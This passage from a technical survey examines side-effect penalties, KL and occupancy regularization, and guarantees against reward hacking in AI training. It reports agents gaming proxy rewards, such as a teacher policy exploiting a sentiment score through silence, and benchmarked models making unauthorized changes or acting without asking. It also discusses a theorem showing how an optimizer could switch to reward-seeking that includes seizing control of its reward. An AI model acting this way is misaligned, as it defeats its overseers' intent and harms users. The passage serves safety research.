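| AUP, inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
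| Relative reachability, inaction | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate, which supports the idea that the values of different goals are linked. The off-switch results depend more on the details. An agent using stepwise AUP without rollouts disabled the switch, because the penalty compared disabling it now with disabling it one step later. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with starting-state penalties did not disable the switch.

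### The open door

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the stepwise baseline, which had looked like the best choice, fails even with rollouts. An agent has to leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives a penalty for it. The agent accepts the penalty because it has to open the door to do its task. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't cancel the earlier penalty. Because AUP uses absolute differences, closing the door can even incur a second penalty for changing what would otherwise have happened.

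Closing the door is also offsetting, but it is desirable because opening the door was only a means to the task and nobody wanted the vase broken. In the conveyor-belt example, keeping the vase safe was the purpose of the task. Switching to the stepwise baseline removes the incentive that the inaction baseline creates for both kinds of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues now recommended the inaction baseline, with a task reward that continues for as long as the vase is safe, so that the agent would lose reward by breaking it.

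In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harm in the rewarded states. An agent that keeps earning reward after it finishes a task also has a reason to avoid being shut down. Some tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state to reward. They conclude that the problem needs a new baseline, perhaps one that uses a causal model to distinguish the consequences of completing a task from those of the steps toward it.

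The 2020 paper also replaced the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. In deterministic environments, this bonus gives the same incentives as relative reachability. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. With an inaction baseline and the bonus calculated exactly, the agent caused no interference or side effects in any environment where exact calculation was feasible. The calculation needed too much memory for the hardest puzzle, which had three boxes and three coins. There, an agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

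### Larger environments

Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, which is impossible in all but tiny worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Disturbing fragile green patterns does not affect its reward but counts as a side effect. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

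To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the final grid with the grid that would have developed without the agent. Both grids can depend on chance, so they average each one over 1,000 time steps. They trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table shows results for the task of removing patterns, with task performance and side effects as fractions of their maximum.

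| Levels | λ | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Static | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| With spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| With spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| With spawners | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In static levels, the penalty reduces side effects and lowers performance modestly. In levels with spawners, the agent destroys yellow patterns on a large scale because they were not there at the start. A yellow score of about 0.1 is noise, so at λ = 0.5 the penalty raises disturbance from almost none to nearly the maximum. At λ = 1.5 the agent causes little harm because it does almost nothing. In a third kind of level, where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

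AUP did better in the same environment. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single auxiliary reward from a neural network trained to compress images of the game into one number. Compared with an agent trained without a penalty, the AUP agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects on a pattern-creation task with spawners. It caused 28% of the side effects on an easy static creation task, 63% on a harder one, where it also earned less reward, and about 75% on a removal task.

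These results show that AUP can work outside tiny grids, but they don't explain why. Agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than those with one, although adding more had helped in the small grids. With the same settings on other levels of the easy creation task, AUP's side effects were just over half those of the unpenalized agent, rather than 28%. Turner and colleagues also evaluated the agents in the main comparison on the same levels used to train them. In static levels, agents with a starting-state penalty sometimes caused fewer side effects than AUP agents, though they earned less reward.

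### When doing nothing is a bad default

Every baseline so far treats inaction as harmless. Lindner and colleagues point out that this fails for any system that must act continuously to stay in control. If an agent is driving on a highway, doing nothing causes a crash. Wainwright and Eckersley note that a stepwise penalty might therefore teach it to stop steering. The unsafe default also leaves other harm unpenalized. In an example from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road would crash at any moment without steering, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for every task.

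The rollouts have a similar problem, because they usually assume the agent does nothing after its current action. An agent considering a jump would have to evaluate it as if it could not prepare to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

Any baseline that is a single specific state works poorly in chaotic environments. If every ordinary movement eventually changes the weather, every action is a large deviation, and either the agent stops acting or the penalty must be so weak that it permits real harm. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probability distributions over states instead, as Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested, and using a divergence between them as the penalty, but they knew of no implementation at the time.

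An example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues shows a weakness of this proposal. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent is supposed to leave the person alone in those cases and not break the vase in the others. The agent could instead stop the person every time and break the vase itself in one of every nine remaining cases. The vase would still be broken 10% of the time, so comparing the probabilities of the vase's state would show no impact.

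A measure of change also has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The controller might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. No choice of λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one allows the toxic reaction. Auxiliary rewards for clean air would help, but the designers would again have to specify what they care about.

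It is also risky to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might go past the safe range. There may be no safe range if the mere news that the AI did something would have a large effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead adjusts the weight of an AUP-like penalty during use, raising it after each observed violation.

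### The KL penalty in the same terms

The KL penalty has the same three parts as AUP with a stepwise baseline:

| Part | Stepwise AUP | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Doing nothing at this step | What the reference policy would do next, given the text so far |
| Deviation measure | Change in how well the agent could pursue other goals | Average log of how much likelier each choice has become |
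| Effect of a very large weight | The agent does nothing | The agent behaves like the reference policy |

The main difference from an inaction baseline is that the reference policy acts. This removes the highway problem, because a reference that drives competently keeps the car on the road. Spilling coffee incurs a penalty if the reference seldom does it. The divergence also stays finite, because the KL penalty compares two systems that could both have written the same text, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein compared an active AI with an absent one.

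Armstrong and Levinstein had considered an active baseline of this kind. If the AI stays off, a person or a chatbot writes the message in its place. The lowest-impact behavior is then a perfect imitation of the substitute. They wanted more than imitation, so they suggested allowing for one specified success. Suppose the substitute would recommend one of 1,000 stocks at random, and the AI is allowed to recommend the one that will do best. The substitute could have given the same advice, and the AI only makes the best recommendation more likely. In the terms used here, the AI departs from the substitute by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and makes the same choice as a quantilizer with q = 0.001.

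With an active baseline, the reference policy's own side effects incur no penalty, however large they are. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues defend inaction as a default even when it leads to bad outcomes, arguing that the agent does not cause them. That defense does not extend to a reference policy that sends emails or deletes files, because the new system causes the same effects when it takes the same actions.

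Current language models do have such effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its baseline is the set of changes that the user authorized, rather than inaction or a reference policy. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer about an outage should not also comment on the internal ticket. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the rate was 12.8%, but that figure includes runs on ambiguous requests, which had no goal that a model could fail to achieve. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. The benchmark counts unauthorized changes but does not measure the harm they did.

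A KL penalty would have little effect on how the models handle the ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward a colleague's email when two emails match the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. If a model with that rate served as the reference policy, further training could make it always act without asking, with a KL divergence of only 0.95 nats per ambiguous request. Training it to always ask would produce a divergence of 0.49 nats. The penalty would hardly discourage either change, so the outcome would depend on which behavior the reward favored.

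### Which failures carry over

The problem of interference does not carry over to the KL penalty. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues says there is an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed, some policy scores better than the baseline policy on the penalty or bonus alone. Under the KL penalty, the reference policy scores exactly zero and every other policy scores zero or worse, so there is no such incentive. This holds even in random environments, whereas the paper proves it for its own method only in deterministic ones. An agent may still take the sushi if its task reward favors doing so or if the reference policy tends to take it.

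The KL penalty also mostly removes the incentive to undo the task's own benefits. It is a sum over tokens, so later actions can't cancel the penalty for an early departure. Suppose the reference policy rarely rescues vases and the new policy always does. Putting a rescued vase back doesn't reduce the penalty for rescuing it, and adds to the total if the reference policy would have left the rescued vase alone. The exception is a reference policy that would put the vase back, perhaps because it has learned to return things to where it found them. In that case, leaving the vase safe adds to the penalty.

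The KL penalty has a weaker form of the open-door problem. After penalizing the agent for opening the door, it compares the agent's next choice with what the reference policy would do in front of an open door. If the reference policy closes doors behind it 95% of the time, always leaving the door open incurs a penalty of 3.0 nats. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, which the stepwise inaction baseline does not. But if the reference policy would walk on, the agent incurs no penalty for doing the same, even though the vase will break and the reference policy would never have opened the door. Rollouts of the reference policy would not change this, because the vase breaks in them too.

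The KL penalty does not depend on when other delayed effects occur. Putting a vase on the belt incurs the same penalty whether the vase breaks at once or a year later, because the penalty depends on the choice and not on its outcome. For the same reason, chaos does not affect the penalty. Two replies drawn from the reference policy may differ in almost every word and have quite different consequences, yet the divergence between the policy and itself is zero.

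A penalty that ignores outcomes cannot scale with harm. If the reference policy would break one vase 1% of the time and every vase in the house another 1% of the time, making either outcome certain incurs a KL penalty of 4.6 nats. The penalty would be the same for an equally rare but harmless turn of phrase. Relative reachability was designed to distinguish the two vase outcomes.

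## Charging for actions or for consequences

Suppose an agent finishes a programming task, deletes its temporary files and sends a 300-token report. One time in a thousand, the reference policy deletes the whole project folder by mistake. If training makes this mistake certain, it adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence from the reference policy. If training only changes the style of the report, at 0.1 nats per token, it adds 30 nats. By this measure, changing the report's style is a departure more than four times as large as deleting the project.

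The mismatch arises because an action's effects depend on the environment. A command only a few tokens long can make a computer do great damage. Small changes can also accumulate. If an insulin pump gives slightly too little at every dose, the patient's blood sugar may end up far above the healthy range.

### A few tokens can redirect a whole reply

Training can also leave a model's predictions almost unchanged at most positions within a single text. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions trained to earn reward for correct answers. The team compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the pretrained model's at every position in the trained model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. More than 98% of positions showed almost no difference with one training recipe (SimpleRL), and more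 than 83% with another (DAPO), even though DAPO has no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

The team then let the pretrained model write solutions, but replaced its next token with the SimpleRL model's wherever the two models differed by more than a set threshold. Replacing about 4% of the tokens, or 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly the SimpleRL model's level. Conversely, 29 tokens from the pretrained model were enough to lower the SimpleRL model's accuracy to 8%. Reproducing the DAPO model's larger gain, from 8% to over 44%, required replacing 280 tokens, or about 8% of the tokens.

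Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. Even where the models differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the pretrained model's top three more than 80% of the time. A KL penalty is therefore unlikely to penalize these choices much more than others. If training had raised the probability of each of the 38 replacements from one in five to one, they would add 61 nats in total, or about 0.06 nats per token over the whole solution.

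These experiments measured accuracy in mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about side effects. They do show that a policy can reach a very different result through steps that are plausible under the reference policy. An agent could reach a very different state of the world in the same way.

### From actions to visited states

One remedy is to compare where two policies go instead of what they do at each step. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the distribution of states, or of states and actions, that it visits over time. For a state s and an action a, it is

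μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over steps t of γᵗ × [1 if the policy takes a in s at step t, otherwise 0]

The discount factor γ is below one, and multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. The policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) × reward(s, a) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average reward under every reward function of state and action, including the true reward, which nobody has written down.

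For a chatbot that gives one reply to each prompt, it makes no difference whether the penalty applies to actions or to their consequences. The state is the prompt, and both policies receive the same prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels when we divide one occupancy measure by the other. This leaves only the ratio of the probabilities that the two policies assign to the reply. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove in *Correlated Proxies* that KL, chi-squared and related divergences are then the same for actions as for occupancy measures. If each token counts as a separate action, the two KL divergences still agree up to a constant factor, because only one sequence of tokens can produce a given text.

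In most environments, how much a policy's actions change does not determine how much their consequences change. Two routes through a building can end in the same room, so a policy can change many of its actions and still spend nearly all its time in the same place. It can also change one action slightly, at a junction it passes often, and end up somewhere the reference policy seldom goes.

### What a correlated proxy guarantees

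Proving anything about the true reward requires assuming some connection between it and the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the two are correlated across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and they call a proxy *r-correlated* if that correlation coefficient is r, where r is above zero. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy for a short commute. The proxy can still be very wrong about situations that ordinary drivers never create.

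A learned reward model meets this condition if it is accurate on the reference policy's behavior. If its mean squared error there is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. We measure both rewards in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error, which is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the chi-squared bound on hidden costs, applied to occupancy measures, a new policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), where χ² is its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward, which contributes r for each unit it rises. Therefore

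true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

This holds for any policy that visits only states and actions that the reference policy sometimes visits. The right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, so it is at least zero for a policy that maximizes it. That policy's true reward is therefore at least as high as the reference policy's.

A poorer proxy has a larger factor 1/r, but its larger penalty outweighs this. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the proxy gain cannot exceed one standard deviation, so the guaranteed true gain is at most 0.63 standard deviations if r is 0.9 and 0.27 if r is 0.5.

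It is also easier to guarantee that a policy avoids reward hacking than that it improves on the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the right-hand side never rises above zero, so maximizing it there would not guarantee improvement.

### Why penalties on actions give no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give such a guarantee. Their theorem covers any penalty that is an increasing function of the average divergence over the states the policy visits, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation. For every such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy raises the penalized proxy and lowers the true reward.

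Their construction has four states. With a correlation of 0.5, the agent spends three quarters of its time in two states where its actions have no effect and the proxy is correct. It spends the rest in a part of the environment that is either intact or ruined. The true reward is 1 if this part is intact and −1 if it is ruined, and the proxy swaps these values. The agent can ruin this part but cannot repair it.

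While the state is intact, the reference policy ruins it with probability 1 − γ at each step, and the new policy ruins it with twice that probability. The table shows the results for two values of γ.

| γ | Chance of ruin per step | Average action KL per step | Proxy gain | True gain | √((1 − r²) × χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.00033 nats | 0.083 | −0.083 | 0.144 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.00003 nats | 0.083 | −0.083 | 0.144 |

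As γ approaches one, the agent has more time to act, so a smaller change in its actions can do the same damage. Between the two rows, the average action KL falls by a factor of ten while the loss of true reward stays the same. For any fixed penalty per nat, a γ close enough to one makes the action penalty smaller than the proxy gain. The occupancy penalty, in the last column, exceeds the proxy gain in both rows, so the objective with that penalty favors the reference policy.

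The result depends on averaging the penalty over time. If we instead sum the KL divergence with the same discounting, the total is about 0.03 nats in both rows. This discounted total is never smaller than the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures, because a policy can shift the states it visits only through its actions. Limiting the total therefore limits how far the visited states can shift. The KL penalty in language-model training is usually a total over the tokens of a reply, so it keeps some of this protection.

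A limit on total departure is hard to use for long jobs, however. An agent that departs from the reference policy by only 0.01 nats at each of 10,000 steps accumulates 100 nats, enough to guarantee an outcome that the reference policy would produce once in 10⁴³ attempts. A limit low enough to rule this out might also prevent the agent from improving at anything.

### Tests in five environments

Nobody can compute the occupancy measure of a neural-network policy directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell which policy produced a given state and action. A perfectly trained discriminator would output the log of the ratio. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps:

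1. Run the new policy and the reference policy, and record the states and actions of each.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish the two sets.
3. Subtract a penalty from the proxy reward wherever the discriminator finds the new policy overrepresented.
4. Update the policy with PPO, using the adjusted reward.

Because the penalty is part of the reward, the policy also learns to avoid earlier actions that lead to heavily penalized states.

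They tested penalties on actions and on occupancy in four simulated environments, and penalties on actions alone in a fifth, chat training, where the two are equivalent:

- In the traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commute time. An agent can raise the average speed by stopping on the ramp, which blocks the cars behind it and keeps the highway clear.
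- In the pandemic task, it sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost.
- In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin, and the true reward measures the risk to the patient's health.
- In the tomato task, a robot waters plants on a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered.
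- In the chat task, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters earns reward from a very small reward model. A much larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
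| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

The difference is clearest in the glucose task. A policy whose actions stayed close to the reference gave slightly less insulin, and the patient's typical glucose level drifted far out of the healthy range. None of the 14 strengths tested for the action KL penalty beat the reference policy. Moving the KL penalty from actions to occupancy raised the score from −73.4 to −48.9, and replacing KL with chi-squared added only another 1.3. In the tomato task, the choice of divergence mattered more. In traffic, every penalty in the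 table prevented the hack and beat the reference policy, so penalizing actions was nearly good enough.

In chat training, the only choice is which divergence to use. The median scores for chi-squared and KL were close, but chi-squared was more reliable. When another language model compared the trained models' replies with the reference policy's, the chi-squared models won 52% to 54% of the comparisons in all five runs. For KL, the range was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

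The table's figures are optimistic for every method, because each was taken at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. The occupancy results also depended on penalty strength. In the glucose task, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions scored −47.5 at its best setting and −113.3 at five times that strength, the latter well below the reference policy's score. In theory, a stronger penalty should bring the policy back toward the reference, so errors in the estimated penalty or unstable training may explain the drop.

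### The worst reward that fits the correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same assumption to derive a sharper objective. They treat the true reward as unknown, except for its correlation with the proxy, and train the policy to maximize its worst-case reward over all reward functions consistent with that correlation.

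The adversary's problem has an exact solution, which is easiest to see as geometry. Think of the standardized proxy as an arrow of length one. The true reward is another arrow of length one, and it must point a distance r along the proxy. The rest of it, of length √(1 − r²), can point in any perpendicular direction. The change in the policy's occupancy is a third arrow, of length √χ², which points a distance P along the proxy, where P is the proxy gain. The adversary aims the free part of the true reward directly against the rest of that change. The worst possible true gain is therefore

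r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

In the four-state example, the earlier bound allows a loss of up to 0.122, while this formula gives 0.083, which is exactly what the policy loses. The true reward there is the worst one the correlation permits.

Both formulas leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation assumption places no constraint on the true reward there, so that reward could be arbitrarily low. Even rare visits would matter if one of those states were a catastrophe. An exact chi-squared penalty would be infinite for such a visit, but an estimated one is finite. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained with ORPO did make such visits. In the tomato task, these policies spent 0.025% of their time on states and actions that did not appear in 1,000 runs of the reference policy, compared with 0.001% for the max-min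 method.

Part of the problem was a poorly trained discriminator. In the original ORPO code for the traffic task, its loss stayed near 1.4, which is what random guessing produces. Liu and colleagues brought the loss below 0.2 by making 200 passes over the data in each round, which doubled the training time to about 10 hours. In the glucose task, better discriminator training raised the time from about 7 hours to 37. Their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The proof also assumes that the ratio of the two occupancy measures stays within fixed limits, which excludes states that only one of the policies visits.

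The max-min policies did much better than ORPO under the worst reward that fits the correlation. In the glucose task they scored −1.7, compared with −27.5 for ORPO. They were trained to maximize this score, so the comparison favors them. Under the actual true reward, the two methods were close in the glucose task, and max-min did somewhat worse than ORPO in traffic, tomatoes and chat. These lower scores may be acceptable in exchange for robustness, since the actual true reward in a new task is unknown.

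Both methods also require a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose it without information about the true reward. In the tomato task, max-min training earned a true reward of 8.24 with r set to 0.4 and 0.16 with r set to 0.7, compared with about 6 for the reference policy. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score a sample of the reference policy's states and actions and estimating the correlation from those scores. The choice of r would then be based on data, but only from situations that the reference policy already produces.

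### What counts as a state

Laidlaw and colleagues expect penalties on actions and on occupancy to diverge once developers train language-model agents over long conversations and with tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If a state is the full transcript, including everything the tools return, then only one history can lead to each state. The tools' output probabilities also cancel, because both policies use the same tools. The KL divergence between the occupancy measures therefore equals the discounted sum of the action-level divergences. Rephrasing a report would again count as a large departure, because it leads to a transcript that the reference policy would rarely produce.

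To penalize consequences, the designers have to leave the report's wording out of the state they measure. If the state is only the contents of the disk at the end of the job, rephrasing the report has a chi-squared divergence of zero, while making it certain that the project folder is deleted has a divergence of 999. This ranks the two changes correctly, but only because the designers decided that files matter and phrasing does not. The penalty would not count a false statement in the report that led someone to shut down a server.

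Like the KL penalty, an occupancy penalty does not depend on how harmful a departure is. If the reference policy leaves a harmless log file once in a thousand jobs, always leaving one has the same divergence of 999 as always deleting the project. Attainable utility preservation was meant to distinguish such cases. An occupancy penalty is closer to the proposal by Lindner and colleagues to compare probability distributions over states. Neither penalizes accidents that an agent causes exactly as often as they would have happened anyway.

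A penalty on consequences has the advantage of counting a lasting change at every later step, while a penalty on actions counts only the action that caused it. But the simulated environments used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives everything after step 500 less than 1% of the total weight. An effect that appears after training episodes end has no weight unless the state contains an earlier sign of it.

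Staying near the reference policy's states can rule out much of the possible benefit. In the glucose task, the best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the best result, from a KL penalty on states alone, was only 21%.

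## When the reference only predicts what trusted people would do

The guarantees so far limit how far a new policy can move from the reference policy, so they are only as good as the reference policy. For a language model, the reference policy is usually a network that predicts what people would write. Developers may have good reason to trust those people to avoid certain disasters, whatever their other faults and biases. But the penalty measures distance from the network's predictions, not from what those people would actually write. Cohen and colleagues showed that total-variation limits fail even when the reference is a perfect copy of a trusted person. They argue that limits on KL divergence also become unreliable when the reference only predicts what that person would do.

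### Near the model, far from the people

Training the reference to predict people makes KL(people ‖ reference) small, which means that the reference rarely gives a very low probability to what people do. The penalty keeps KL(new ‖ reference) small. For safety, developers want KL(new ‖ people) to be small, but it can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

Suppose the staff of an office never delete their backups, but the reference policy predicts that they delete them 0.5% of the time. Averaged over what the staff do, this error is only 0.005 nats. A new policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the staff's behavior, because it deletes the backups one time in 200. A policy allowed to diverge from the reference by 5.3 nats could delete them every time. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample of this form, which works however small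 the prediction error is.

A good predictor has reason to keep such small probabilities above zero. Giving 0.5% to something that never happens barely increases its loss, but giving zero to something that then happens makes its loss infinite. The less information it has about a situation, the more possibilities it should allow for.

### How few nats a switch to reward-seeking takes

The main theorem in the paper applies this to an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction. The predictor assigns a weight to every program that could describe how people choose their actions. A program's initial weight halves with each additional bit of length. The predictor then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as people act, and the reference policy is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

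The theorem concerns what happens after an unprecedented event, which can be any condition on the history so far that has never held before. One example is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House. The complexity of an event is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes it. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program in the mixture and add an instruction. Until the event happens, the new version runs the original program. Afterwards, it searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and predicts that people will follow it.
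2. The added code has to recognize the event, compute the reward, set the target and run the search. If this takes Δ bits, the altered program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
3. Both versions made the same predictions about everything before the event, so no amount of earlier data can have changed the ratio of their weights.
4. The same holds for every program in the mixture. When the event first happens, the altered programs therefore have a combined weight of at least 2^−Δ.
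5. The reference policy then gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The KL divergence of the reward-seeking policy from the reference policy is at most Δ × ln 2, or 0.69 nats per bit.

If Δ were 20 bits, switching to near-optimal reward-seeking would take at most 13.9 nats, however long the policy then ran. The policy can also match the reference policy until the event happens, which uses none of its budget, and then use the whole budget for the switch.

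Cohen and colleagues describe the fixed part of Δ, the code for a search and Bayes' rule, as small, but a small program could still be hundreds or thousands of bits long. A thousand bits is 693 nats, far more than the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short continuation. If an agent works for months, though, small departures at every token could also add up to 693 nats. The reward adds little to Δ if the agent receives it as an observation, because the code then only has to add up the rewards.

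The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy exists within the budget. The best policy within that budget would earn at least as much reward, so an optimizer that found it would also be near-optimal. Whether this is dangerous depends on whether an agent can keep its reward near the maximum only by harmful means, such as taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work for this premise. Someone who thinks the highest-scoring behavior in a given task is harmless can accept the theorem without alarm.

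### Why more data helps so slowly

The bound does not depend on how many human actions the predictor has learned from. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you in the past month with the simplest new thing that happened in the second month of your life.

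They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as the event. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the hundredth power, have very short descriptions, so however many steps have passed, there is always a later one that is easy to describe.

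The proof doesn't show that this step will come soon, and an agent that runs for a few thousand steps may never reach it. But simple novelties also turn up in ordinary life. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

The predictor may still be safe when run on its own. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation. They reject the argument that a predictor might come to expect optimal behavior because "achieve this goal optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve it as a person would". They reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that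 a model in which people act optimally in a few special contexts and like people everywhere else is needlessly complicated.

The altered programs in the theorem are cumbersome in this way, and their extra length keeps their weight low. If Δ is 20, they have about a millionth of the total weight, so sampling from the predictor would almost never produce the behavior they predict. But an optimizer allowed to depart from the predictor by 14 nats could produce that behavior every time.

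### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model has this weakness by setting up conversations between a teacher and a student. The pretrained model Mixtral 8x7B wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

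They first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat but couldn't find a setting that worked. At low settings, the penalty became negligible once the teacher found a strategy with enough reward, and at settings high enough to prevent this, the teacher learned nothing. They then built a policy that could not exceed a set number of nats per episode. At each token, the network chose how much of the remaining budget to use. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its teacher learned to earn much less reward than the teachers in the other runs.

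The trained teachers tended to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns leave room for more student replies before the episode ends. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used hardly any nats. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit even more turns into the episode. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough budget for that, and it kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

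Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare transcripts in pairs. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimized teacher on each question.

| Comparison | Which teacher is better? | Which is more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy over 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Reference policy over 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher over 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

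With a budget of 10 nats, a trained policy can always do something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is more than 10 nats from real teachers while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. Their doubt is a guess, since nobody measured how real teachers behave. Mixtral also learned from web text that includes blank forms and broken transcripts, so after several empty turns, another one may be a fair prediction.

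The experiment supports much of the theorem's argument. A predictor does assign some probability to simple behavior that people would be unlikely to show, and an optimizer can find that behavior and get the predictor to keep predicting it, with a KL divergence of a few nats. The experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal reward-seeking is itself simple. Silence is probably close to optimal for this reward, but as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, that is not why it is simple. Mixtral is also not an explicitly Bayesian predictor, and the result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

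### Total nats and nats per token

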